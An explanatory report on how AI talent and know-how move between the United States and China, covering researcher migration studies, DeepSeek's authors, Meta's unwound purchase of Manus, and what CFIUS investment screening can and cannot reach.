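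In the 2025 group, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022 the shares were 27% and 46%, though those figures come from a much smaller sample. China's gain came mostly from educating more researchers and keeping more of them. In 2025, 57% of the group had a first degree from a Chinese university and 13% had one from an American university. Of those with a Chinese first degree, 69% worked in China, up from 57% in 2022. Ma and Yang suggest that the Chinese AI industry now offers more jobs and that US visa rules have become tighter.

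The United States still attracts far more researchers than it loses. Ma and Yang report a net gain of 2,145 people for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures appear to come from comparing where people work now with where they took their first degree, not from counting moves made in 2025. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article by Ma, gives the sample as 10,280 people. The American share of jobs is 21 percentage points higher than the American share of first degrees, a difference of about 2,160 people, which is close to the published gain. The figures therefore probably cover moves over whole careers, and many of the people counted first crossed the border as students.

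Another of Ma and Yang's figures has caused the same confusion. For every researcher with an American first degree working in China, 30 with a Chinese first degree worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) presents this ratio as if one person had made "the reverse move" from the United States for every 30 Chinese researchers working there, but the ratio does not measure how many Chinese researchers went home. IANS usefully cautions that many people in the sample chose their country years ago, so the latest US visa restrictions and research cuts may not show up yet.

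Finding out how many go home requires following the same people over time. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) did this in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, using a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of these, 100 had Chinese first degrees and were studying or working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the margin of error is around seven percentage points. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified institutions by where they are headquartered, so a researcher who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's Beijing lab might count as having stayed.

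In November 2025, Metz and Tan covered these results in the New York Times article *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, along with a study by alphaXiv, a company that tracks AI research. They reported alphaXiv's finding that American and Chinese researchers had worked together more often since 2018 than researchers from any other two countries. Microsoft alone had shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers. Joint papers bring researchers into contact, and some know-how can pass between them without anyone changing employer.

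### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public database of research publications, and found affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever had Chinese affiliations, and 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. Most of those 49 had spent just one year in the United States, and nine had spent five years or more.

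A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added two later DeepSeek papers, raising the number of authors to 356, but the proportions hardly changed. Of the 271 people with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had some American affiliation, and most of them were now in China.

The details are less reliable than the totals suggest. The American institutions in the 2025 study include a children's hospital, the copyright organisation Creative Commons and ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers. The study also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although published accounts of his life describe an education and career in China. OpenAlex has probably merged the records of some people who share a name. That would exaggerate foreign ties, so the share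 with purely Chinese careers could be higher than 55%. Jobs that led to no publications would be missing, which would understate foreign ties. Some of the 223 worked in data annotation, business or compliance rather than research.

Zegart and Johnston's data cannot support their conclusion that the United States trains Chinese researchers and then fails to keep them, because everyone in the sample worked on a DeepSeek paper. The sample would exclude a student from Beijing who took a doctorate at Stanford and then joined Google. Sheehan and Zhuang's study is smaller, but it is much better evidence on who stays, and it supports the opposite conclusion. The DeepSeek data do support Zegart and Johnston's other main claim, that China can staff a frontier developer largely with people who have never worked abroad. If so, limits on hiring from American labs would have done little to stop DeepSeek.

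### Senior moves from American labs to Chinese companies

Other Chinese companies have recruited leaders directly from American labs. In early 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a Google vice president who had worked there for 17 years. Wu had been one of the main researchers behind Google's Gemini models and joined ByteDance to help lead its AI research, according to Osawa and Victor's *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies*.

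Tencent recruited the OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu, who joined in December 2025 and now leads its foundation model work. (Another researcher of the same name left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly described China as a security threat.) Tian Yonglong, who had earlier worked at Google DeepMind, moved from OpenAI to Tencent in July 2026. By September, Tian was running Tencent's work on models that handle images as well as text and reporting to Yao, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026).

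Tencent has described some of Yao's changes. According to 郑 (2026), in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*, Yao removed a large amount of unhelpful training data and put more effort into the quality of the rest. Tencent's model team also stopped trying to rank highly on public leaderboards and began to develop its models together with the company's consumer chatbot. In Tencent's own tests, its Hy3 model, released in July 2026, made less than half as many factual errors as the preview version from April. These decisions required no stolen files, only the kind of judgement that people acquire by working on large models. However, Tencent also used more computing power in the later stages of training Hy3, so Yao's share of the improvement is unclear.

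Once know-how reaches a Chinese company, ordinary job changes can spread it further. ByteDance has reportedly hired Guo Daya, one of 31 people who worked on all five of DeepSeek's early papers. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) cites a report that Guo's pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year if ByteDance's stock options do well. ByteDance has also lost many people to Tencent, so an idea that Wu brought from Google in 2025 may already be in use at more than one Chinese developer.

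### Why counting people does not measure know-how

Over their whole careers, more researchers still move from China to the United States than the other way, although the gap is narrowing as more Chinese researchers stay at home. American labs benefit a great deal from this movement. When Meta announced a new AI lab in June 2025, seven of the 11 researchers it named had been born in China (Metz and Tan). 凤凰网 reports that The Economist found 15% of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university.

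A student who leaves Tsinghua University for Stanford brings talent but little unpublished know-how, and learns most of what they later know about frontier models by working in an American lab. If the same person returns to Beijing 15 years later, a head count shows no net movement, even though almost all the know-how transferred went to China. The exchange can be uneven, as with Yang Zhilin, one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left for Chinese institutions. He earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

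Conference papers are also a poor guide to who holds valuable secrets. Leading companies publish little about their best models, so a count of NeurIPS authors may miss an engineer who keeps a training run going on thousands of chips but include a professor with no access to a large model. Know-how also loses value with age. Yao had joined Tencent by the end of 2025, so he saw none of OpenAI's internal work in 2026. To stay up to date, Tencent would need to keep hiring or have a team good enough to make the next discoveries itself.

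## Buying or funding a foreign AI startup

A company that wants more than individual recruits can buy a startup or take a stake in it. What it learns depends on the size of its stake and the terms of the contract.

### What investors can learn

A passive investor buys shares hoping that they gain value. It receives financial statements and may vote on major decisions such as a sale. It learns little about how the company builds its models beyond what the founders present to all potential investors, including those who decline to invest.

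Some investors also get a seat on the board. Directors vote on the company's plans and normally have a legal duty to keep its secrets. Observers attend meetings without a vote, and their duties depend on what they signed. Both usually read the board papers, which rarely contain code but in an AI company may explain how much computing power the next model needs or why the engineers gave up on a method.

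An investor can negotiate access to a startup's technology separately from shares and board seats. Microsoft never controlled OpenAI, and for part of 2024 it had only a non-voting observer on the board, but its contracts gave it the right to use OpenAI's models and other intellectual property. A government that looked only at shares and board seats would miss these contractual rights.

Joint ventures, which spread know-how in China's car industry, have also transferred chip technology to China. In 2016 the American chip designer AMD formed joint ventures with a Chinese partner, Tianjin Haiguang, and licensed processor designs to them for $293 million plus royalties. The ventures adapted the designs for servers in China. AMD later said that it had briefed several US agencies beforehand and that none had objected. In June 2019 BIS put the partner and the ventures on the Entity List. This cut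 off their access to American technology, but the Chinese engineers kept the knowledge they had already gained.

A company with full control of a startup can demand everything the startup has, but it cannot make people stay. Buyers therefore often spread part of the payment to founders and senior engineers over several years.

| Level of involvement | Model weights and code | Written methods | Tacit knowledge |
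|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | None | Little beyond the pitch to investors | Almost none |
| Board or observer seat | Only under a separate contract | Summaries in board papers | Some sense of what is working |
| Joint venture | Whatever a partner licenses to it | What the venture needs for its products | A good deal, if the partner sends staff |
| Full control | All | All | Whatever the staff who stay pass on |

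Know-how can also flow from the investor to the startup. A venture capital firm may help a young company recruit engineers and find customers, and can warn it about mistakes other startups have made.

### Chinese money in American startups

In the 2010s American officials worried mainly about Chinese investors learning from American startups. Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh studied this for the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley. Their January 2018 report, *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, found that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16% of American venture deals between 2015 and 2017. From 2010 to 2017 they joined 81 funding rounds for AI companies, worth about $1.3 billion in all.

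The totals include money that other investors put into the same rounds, so the Chinese contribution was smaller. The study also counted deals rather than transfers of know-how, so a Chinese fund with 2% of a startup and no board seat would appear in the figures alongside one whose partner visited the engineers every month. Still, Brown and Singh identified a real gap, because CFIUS at the time had little power over stakes that gave the investor no control.

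Chinese venture investment in the United States fell from about $4.7 billion in 2018 to $2.6 billion in 2019, according to estimates by Rhodium Group, a research firm. In August 2018 Congress had extended CFIUS's powers to some minority stakes, and China had been restricting its companies' spending abroad since late 2016, so both governments probably contributed to the decline. American venture investment in China fell even more sharply, from $19.6 billion to $5 billion.

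Most foreign investors in the leading American AI developers now come from countries other than China. SoftBank of Japan and MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, have invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic.

### Google's purchase of DeepMind

DeepMind is the clearest case of a leading AI lab passing into foreign ownership. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. In December 2013 its researchers described a program that learned to play several Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. Google bought the company the following month, reportedly for about £400 million. DeepMind then had several dozen staff and almost no revenue.

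The staff stayed in London, so British universities and employers could still benefit from their presence. But Google could now use DeepMind's code and research, and DeepMind gained access to Google's money and chips. In 2016 DeepMind began moving its research from the Torch software library to Google's TensorFlow, which made it easier for the two companies to share code. Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain team in 2023, and the combined lab develops the Gemini models. An American company ultimately decides where those models run and who may use them.

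The UK government did not stop the sale and probably could not easily have done so. It could generally intervene in a merger on national security grounds only if the target had more than £70 million in UK revenue or the deal created or increased a large market share.

It is unclear whether Britain would have gained more by keeping DeepMind independent. The lab lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Few British investors would have covered such losses in 2014. By the 2020s, though, OpenAI and Anthropic were raising billions without selling themselves outright, so an independent DeepMind might have found the money if it had survived until then.

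### How Manus moved from Beijing to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that uses language models to carry out tasks with little supervision, such as researching a market or building a website. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese startup funded by American investors. An American company bought the startup, but the Chinese government then removed it from American ownership.

Xiao Hong founded the company in 2022. Its first product was a browser extension that gave users several AI models in one place (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). The company released Manus in March 2025 by invitation only, and videos of the agent at work spread quickly. Chinese state media and commentators celebrated Manus as the country's next DeepSeek, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a note by the American law firm O'Melveny.

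In April 2025 the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company behind Manus, valuing it at about $500 million. The US Treasury asked Benchmark whether the deal fell under the outbound investment rules, which had taken effect that January. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that it did not, because Manus built on existing models instead of developing its own and its parent company was incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The Treasury has not published any finding against Benchmark.

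Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in July 2025. According to Chinese press reports at the time, it had about 120 staff in China, moved about 40 engineers to Singapore and dismissed most of the others. It also dropped a planned Chinese version of its product. Moving a company's legal home or headquarters to another country is called redomiciling. For a Chinese AI startup, redomiciling to Singapore can make it easier to raise money from American investors and to use American models that are not offered in China.

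Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. Manus had just reported annualised subscription revenue of over $100 million (Fortune, 2025). Meta bought the whole company instead of making the kind of licence-and-hire deal that American companies had been using, according to Neowin's *Meta acquires Manus AI, plans to integrate agents while keeping service independent*. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its services and operations in China.

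On 8 January 2026 a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said the government would check whether the deal complied with laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment (Caixin, *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal*, 2026). Although the company had moved, by late March the authorities had reportedly barred two of its most important people, Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving China.

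### The order to unwind the deal

On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement gave no reasons. Meta responded that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution" (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). O'Melveny describes the order as the first to reverse a completed deal under investment screening rules that China introduced in 2021.

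Outsiders have had to infer Beijing's reasons. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), an analysis by a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, suggests that officials objected to losing technology, user data and skilled staff to a major American company. Officials probably also saw Manus's move to Singapore as an attempt to escape Chinese rules. Chinese state media had said much the same, writing that Manus had washed itself clean of its origins before going abroad.

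These motives resemble those American officials give for their own controls. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told Chan and colleagues that the ban mirrored American export controls and investment curbs on China. The timing suggests another possible motive, since President Trump was due in Beijing less than a month later and the order gave China something to negotiate over. No public evidence shows that China used the order this way.

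Meta began to separate the companies within weeks. According to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026), it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems from the start of June. It also told its own employees to stop using Manus (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again. It also said it would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December, the day Meta announced the purchase (Manus, 2026, *A Note to Our Users*). By early September, the original founders were running Manus as an independent company again.

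A person close to the deal said that Tencent, HSG (formerly the Chinese arm of the American venture firm Sequoia) and other investors had raised funds to buy Meta's shares in Manus, according to *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The same person said that Chinese capital now dominates the company's ownership. The parties have not published the price, but now財經's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* reported in August that the buyers planned to pay at least as much as Meta had. Several of the buyers were earlier investors who had sold their shares to Meta at a profit.

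On 8 October Manus raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. The deal valued it at $4 billion, or roughly $3.5 billion before the new investment, considerably more than it was worth when Meta bought it. Its annual revenue had grown from about $100 million at the time of the sale to a reported $500 million by June, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

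As far as outsiders can tell, the change of ownership was complete by early December 2026. The authorities had also lifted the travel bans on Xiao and Ji. Manus still had more than 100 staff in Singapore and remained active in Japan and San Francisco, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026). But it was also preparing a product for China, and all 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing.

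### What Meta gained from a company without its own frontier model

Manus ran mainly on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Meta therefore acquired paying customers, a team and the software around the models, but not the weights of a new frontier model or the knowledge of how to train one. That software, which engineers call a harness, describes the available tools to the model, carries out the actions the model selects and controls what is kept in the model's memory.

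Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, praised the team's skill at exploring "the capability overhang of today's models". A capability overhang is what a model could already do with the right software built around it.

Ji described some of this skill in a blog post in July 2025, five months before the sale. An agent works in a loop in which the model reads the record of the task so far and chooses an action, and the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the record. In Manus the model read about 100 times as much text as it wrote. Most of that text was the same at every step, and model providers charge less for text the model has just processed if nothing before it has changed.

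With the Claude model that Ji used as an example, a million tokens (short pieces of text) cost $3 to read the first time, $0.30 to reread and $15 to write. Manus would pay to read 100 tokens for every token written, so at full price, reading would make up about 95% of the bill. Rereading all of that text at the lower price would cut the bill by about 86%, but the real saving would be smaller because every step adds some new text. To keep the discount, Manus avoided changing earlier parts of the record, since even an updated clock time at the top would force the model to process everything again. It also left failed actions in the record because this made the model less likely to repeat them.

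Any competitor could read this advice for free, so Meta presumably paid for knowledge the post left out. Ji wrote that the team had rebuilt its harness four times, and its members would remember many attempts that the blog didn't describe. Such knowledge also saves compute. According to the company, Manus 2.0, released in September 2026, uses up to 23.2% fewer tokens on some tasks than the previous version.

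A harness can also lose its value quickly, because a new model may no longer need a workaround that took months to develop. Meta had the staff and money to build its own agent. According to Deutscher, it did so after the deal collapsed and released an app called Muse. Meta may never have needed Manus, or it may have learned enough by then, but the public evidence does not show which.

Chinese officials may have considered the harness valuable enough to control. According to an AI-generated summary published with Caixin's report, Zhan Kai, a lawyer at Yuanda Partners, said Manus had its own technology for planning, using tools and improving memory. Zhan thought China's list of restricted exports might cover some of it, even though Manus had no foundation model of its own.

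### What an order to unwind can return

Shares and money are the easiest parts of a deal to reverse. Meta could also return Manus's code and delete its own copies, but it would be hard for an outsider to check that no engineer had reused an idea from the code. Tom's Hardware (2026) pointed out that no ban could undo what Meta's engineers had already learned. As of June, Meta had not said how it would show Chinese regulators that it had removed the technology from its systems.

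Those engineers had about five months to work with the Manus team before Meta separated the two companies, which is long enough to learn how Manus's agent works and why its designers rejected the alternatives. But if the CMA's reasoning about Inflection's team also applies to Manus, Beijing recovered the most valuable part of the company when the team left Meta.

China's government may also have obtained American know-how by blocking the sale to Meta. Manus staff could use at least some of Meta's internal data systems until June, and they now work for a company with mostly Chinese owners and a growing office in Beijing. Neither company has said what the staff saw, but it could include Meta's own work on models or agents. US officials have not publicly raised this as a problem.

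Manus deleted user data in August for a different reason. It said it was complying with rules in particular jurisdictions, and it gave the affected users time to save copies. Deleting this data did not remove engineers' knowledge of how the product works.

### Whether moving abroad changes which government decides

Legally, Meta bought a Singaporean company when it acquired Manus, whose parent before the sale was Butterfly Effect Pte. The business, however, traced back to companies registered in Beijing. The Chinese order referred to the Manus "project", which avoided the question of which entity Meta had bought. O'Melveny takes this wording as a sign that regulators were looking past the legal structure to the Chinese business behind it.

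Zhou describes the principle as substance over form. If Chinese engineers developed the main technology in China and the founders still have close ties to the country, regulators may treat a sale as a foreign purchase of a Chinese business, wherever the holding company is. Zhou compares this with CFIUS, which also looks at who would control a technology, not just how the deal is structured. The US Treasury took a similar approach in its inquiry into Benchmark, asking whether Manus was really Chinese despite its Cayman parent. A US proposal would deal specifically with companies that relocate in this way.

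Legal authority is only part of why a Californian company obeyed China's order about a Singaporean one. China could also keep the founders from leaving, and Meta had a lot of business to lose. Its social networks are blocked in China, but Chinese companies that sell abroad bought about $18 billion of advertising from it in 2024, around 11% of its revenue. Meta has not said that this influenced its decision. A buyer without Chinese customers, dealing with founders who had already left China for good, might have ignored the order.

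Redomiciling to Singapore helped Manus for a while. The company found an American buyer, which would have been much harder from Beijing. But the move left Manus subject to China's government as well as Singapore's, and Singapore's does not appear to have blocked or defended the sale.

Lawyers at O'Melveny and JunHe conclude that companies with Chinese origins should assess China's security review before they sign a deal. O'Melveny adds that some may want to approach the regulator voluntarily. Law firms earn fees from such advice, but the Manus case supports it. A later case suggests that the risk extends to businesses that were never Chinese. In November 2026 China blocked SoftBank's $5.4 billion purchase of the robotics division of ABB, a Swiss company, because the division included operations in China. SoftBank and ABB are considering leaving those operations out of the sale. Manus could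 not have done the same, because it had already closed its Chinese operations and its remaining ties to China were the origins of its technology and people.

Beijing's order could keep more companies like Manus in Chinese hands, but it could also unintentionally encourage some future founders to start elsewhere. If moving a finished product to Singapore no longer makes it possible to sell to an American buyer, founders who want that option have a reason to leave China before building anything.

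## CFIUS: what US screening of foreign buyers can reach

China reversed Meta's purchase of Manus under rules it introduced in 2021. The United States has had a similar power since 1988, when Congress allowed the President to block or undo foreign takeovers that threaten national security. The President acts on cases referred by CFIUS, a group of government agencies chaired by the Treasury. CFIUS has strong powers over company purchases, but it can do little about hiring or new research centres.

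### Which deals CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business, whatever the business makes. The definition of control in federal regulations (eCFR, *Control*) includes power that the buyer never uses, and a "dominant minority" of the votes can be enough.

The other terms are broad too. A US business can be a branch office or the American subsidiary of a foreign company. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2025), CFIUS could review a French company's purchase of a German one if the German company had a small marketing office in the United States. A company incorporated in America can also be a foreign person if foreign nationals control it, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke points out. In January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo, a Delaware company controlled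 by a Chinese citizen, to give up chip-making assets it had bought from the American company EMCORE in 2024 for only about $2.9 million.

Since the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, CFIUS can also review a stake too small to give control if the business works with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data about Americans. The investor must also gain at least one of access to non-public technical information, a board seat or observer, or a say in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. There is no minimum percentage. In one of the regulation's examples, a 4% stake is enough because the investor has the right to observe board meetings.

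These conditions match the ways an investor can learn how a startup builds its products. But the rules cover only investors who acquire shares or a right to them, not contracts that give a foreign company technical access without equity. CFIUS also cannot review stakes of 10% or less that are purely passive. Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from the rules on minority stakes, though CFIUS can still review deals that give them control.

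### How a review works

Most filings are voluntary. Buyers file because CFIUS rarely reopens a deal it has cleared but can review an uncleared deal at any time. In July 2025 Trump ordered Suirui, a Chinese videoconferencing company, to sell Jupiter Systems, a Californian display company it had owned since 2020. The Justice Department later went to court to enforce the order, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

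The parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review, and CFIUS can add a 45-day investigation and, in extraordinary circumstances, another 15 days. If CFIUS refers the case to the President, he has 15 days to decide. The whole process can take up to 120 days, but companies often withdraw a notice and file it again to gain time. Dechert advises companies to expect a notice to add three and a half to five months to a deal.

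CFIUS considers both the threat from the buyer and the damage a hostile owner could do with the business. If it finds a risk, it first looks for conditions that would reduce that risk, a process it calls mitigation. According to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, these conditions can prohibit the transfer of trade secrets, separate the two companies' computer networks, restrict communication with the investor or require approval before foreign nationals visit.

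Mitigation can therefore slow the transfer of tacit knowledge as well as files. But a buyer that cannot talk freely to its new engineers loses much of the benefit of owning their company. The limits would also have to last as long as the know-how stayed valuable, but the Trump administration wants fewer open-ended conditions. In its America First Investment Policy of February 2025, it favours specific steps that companies can complete by a set date.

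If mitigation cannot resolve the concern, the companies usually abandon the deal. If they don't, CFIUS can refer it to the President, who may suspend or prohibit it, or order the buyer to sell what it has already bought.

### How export controls limit CFIUS's reach

CFIUS's regulations define "critical technologies" largely by reference to export control lists, which officials judged "the most reliable and accurate means of identifying critical technologies". The term therefore does not necessarily cover the methods for training a frontier model. It includes weapons, nuclear technology, dangerous pathogens and many of the dual-use items on the Commerce Control List, as well as emerging and foundational technologies that the Commerce Department controls under a separate 2018 law.

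The last category could have covered AI. In November 2018 BIS asked the public whether it should control AI as an emerging technology, but it never listed general methods for training models. A startup whose only valuable asset is knowledge of those methods therefore does not have a critical technology. Using controlled chips does not change this, because the rule applies to businesses that develop, make or test a listed item. The startup could still qualify if it makes another listed item, such as encryption software, or holds sensitive data.

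Export controls also determine when a company must file. Under eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, the parties must notify CFIUS at least 30 days before completing a covered deal if the target has a critical technology that would need a licence for export to the investor. No export has to take place. The test is based on a corporate investor's main place of business or an individual investor's nationality. Until 2020, the test was whether the technology was connected with certain listed industries.

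The licence test also applies to large shareholders in the investor. In one of the regulation's examples, the parties must file because the American company would need a licence to export its technology to the country of a person who owns 25% of the buyer, even though it would not need one for the buyer's own country. A Chinese shareholder with a 25% stake in a Singaporean fund could therefore make a filing mandatory even if the fund itself would not.

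A separate rule requires the parties to file if a foreign government holds at least 49% of an investor that acquires 25% or more of a business with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data. The penalty for failing to make a mandatory filing can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

As of August 2026, the government's online code showed no change to the text of the filing rule since 2020. But BIS can change the rule's effect by changing export controls, without any change to the rule's text, and it did so twice in November 2026. It removed the control on the weights of large closed models. That control would probably have made developers of such models critical technology businesses. BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to several countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. If an investor from one of those countries takes a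 board seat at an American company that designs such chips, the investor may now have to notify CFIUS.

The export control lists do not limit what CFIUS can consider once it has a case. A 2022 executive order directed it to weigh a deal's effects on American technological leadership, including in AI. CFIUS can therefore object to the purchase of a whole startup over know-how that would not have allowed it to review a small stake. Mark Skerry, a lawyer who advises companies on CFIUS cases, told MLex (2026) that AI agents were receiving the greatest scrutiny. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS, said at a conference in June that data centres were also a concern and that AI was "top of mind" for its technology team.

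### Five hypothetical deals

Suppose a private Chinese AI company wants know-how from California and is interested in a startup there that trains its own models but has no listed technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The company could try five approaches, and the parties would not have to notify CFIUS of any of them.

| What the Chinese company does | Can CFIUS review it? | Reason |
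|---|---|---|
| Opens a lab in California | No | It creates a new business and does not acquire an existing one |
| Hires ten researchers | No | Employment contracts give it no shares in a US business and no control of one |
| Hires the startup's team and licenses its code | Possibly | Staff and technology together can amount to a US business |
| Takes 8% of the startup and a board observer seat | No, unless its rights amount to control | The startup is not one of the businesses in which CFIUS can review minority stakes |
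| Buys the startup | Yes | It gains control of a US business |

The regulation addresses the first approach with an example, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, of a foreign company that sets up an American subsidiary, builds a plant, hires staff and buys the technology it needs. CFIUS cannot review this as the purchase of a business, though it may have jurisdiction over the land if the site is near a military base. Latham & Watkins advises companies to read the exemption narrowly, because CFIUS may decide that investors who first collected contracts and intellectual property had already assembled a business.

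A company could also open a lab and hire the ten researchers to work there. It would get much of the startup's tacit knowledge without a CFIUS review, but would have no right to the startup's code or weights.

The acqui-hire is the hardest case. According to the regulation's examples, CFIUS cannot review a purchase of software alone or a licence to make armoured vehicles, but it can review a purchase of the whole vehicle operation, including the factories, customer lists, technology and staff (CustomsMobile). A warehouse counts as a business if it comes with its staff, customer list, equipment and software, but not if it is empty.

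An acqui-hire falls between these examples, since the startup usually keeps its code, customers and legal existence. The UK's competition authority found that Inflection's core team and its know-how were enough to count as an enterprise, but this does not bind CFIUS. Still, the Chinese company could not safely assume it had avoided review, because CFIUS first decides whether it has jurisdiction, courts give it considerable deference, and the law covers deals structured to evade review.

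The result for the 8% stake would change if the startup also designed an advanced chip that needed a licence for China. CFIUS could then review the investment because of the observer seat, and the parties would have to file before completing it, even though the researchers' knowledge of how to train models might be the same in both cases.

A purchase of the whole startup would not require a filing, but a sensible Chinese buyer would probably file anyway. Otherwise, it could buy the company, merge the teams and then face an order to sell years later. Approval would be hard to get, and Dechert warns that some Chinese investments in strategic sectors may no longer be commercially practical.

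### What became of the plan to cover labs and talent

In the America First Investment Policy, the administration promised to work with Congress to strengthen CFIUS's authority over greenfield investment, such as new labs. It also promised to restrict foreign adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, especially AI, and to widen the set of emerging technologies that CFIUS could address.

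A presidential memorandum cannot by itself give CFIUS a power that Congress left out of the law. The greenfield exemption was still in the regulations in February 2026. Dechert's review, published later that year, discusses wider powers over new investments and research facilities as something the administration had been told to consider. The latest change to CFIUS's regulations that it describes, from November 2024, concerns penalties, information requests and deadlines for negotiating mitigation. CFIUS's annual report, published in August 2026, lists new work on farmland, compliance and faster reviews, but no new power over labs or hiring.

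Neither Congress nor the Treasury appears to have carried out this part of the policy by early December 2026. The administration has discussed setting up a joint "Board of Investment" with China, but Dechert describes the idea as undefined and cautions investors not to assume that it changes CFIUS's powers.

Extending the law to new Chinese labs would be fairly simple, since an official could approve or refuse a named company's plan for a site. But it could also harm the United States. Baidu's lab in Silicon Valley trained researchers who later worked for American developers, and a ban would have prevented that. Hiring would be much harder to screen, because CFIUS reviews a few hundred deals a year and one large technology company can hire more people than that in a month.

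### Faster reviews for allies, and Gulf stakes in American labs

The administration has made more progress on the policy's other aim, attracting money from friendly countries. In May 2025 the Treasury announced what became the Known Investor Program. Foreign investors would give CFIUS detailed information about themselves in advance so it could review their deals faster. The Treasury published draft conditions in February 2026. An investor would need to have brought at least three covered deals to CFIUS in the previous three years and expect to bring another within a year, according to Milbank's *CFIUS Proposes Known Investor Program* (2026). It would also need a clean compliance record.

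The draft for CFIUS's Known Investor Program included questions about investors' history with CFIUS and their ties to adversary countries or parties under sanctions, but it did not restrict the programme to particular countries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). CFIUS said in its annual report that it had launched a pilot in 2025. Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026) reports that the full programme is not expected until 2027. Membership would not exempt an investor from review or guarantee approval.

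An investor from an allied country can still have an owner or partner from a country the US distrusts. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* gives the example of a German drug company that wanted to buy another German company with US operations. CFIUS raised concerns because the buyer belonged to a Chinese investment firm. The programme would collect ownership information beforehand, because a faster process would save little time if officials had to trace ownership for every deal.

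In AI, this matters most for the Gulf's state funds. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the fast track is meant to include sovereign wealth funds that avoid partnerships with US adversaries. Investors from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) submitted 61 notices between 2023 and 2025, more than investors from any other country except China and Japan. Some would therefore easily meet a requirement for three recent deals, but their business ties to China could be a bigger obstacle.

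Gulf funds own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, but none is publicly known to own close to 25% of either company. The filing rule for state investors therefore probably does not apply. CFIUS could still review a smaller stake that came with a board seat or access to technical information if the lab held enough sensitive data. A chatbot company that stores health information about more than a million people might well qualify.

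A purely financial stake would avoid CFIUS review. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which Wired obtained, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the company would seek this kind of investment from the Gulf. CFIUS must keep filings confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether it has examined a particular stake or imposed conditions on it.

### What CFIUS did in 2025

CFIUS published its latest figures on 7 August 2026. It considered 347 filings in 2025 (207 notices and 140 declarations). This was the first increase in the total since 2022, according to Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). CFIUS cleared 67% of the deals within the first review period, not counting days when the government lacked funding.

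| Outcome of the 207 notices filed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Went to a full investigation | 114 |
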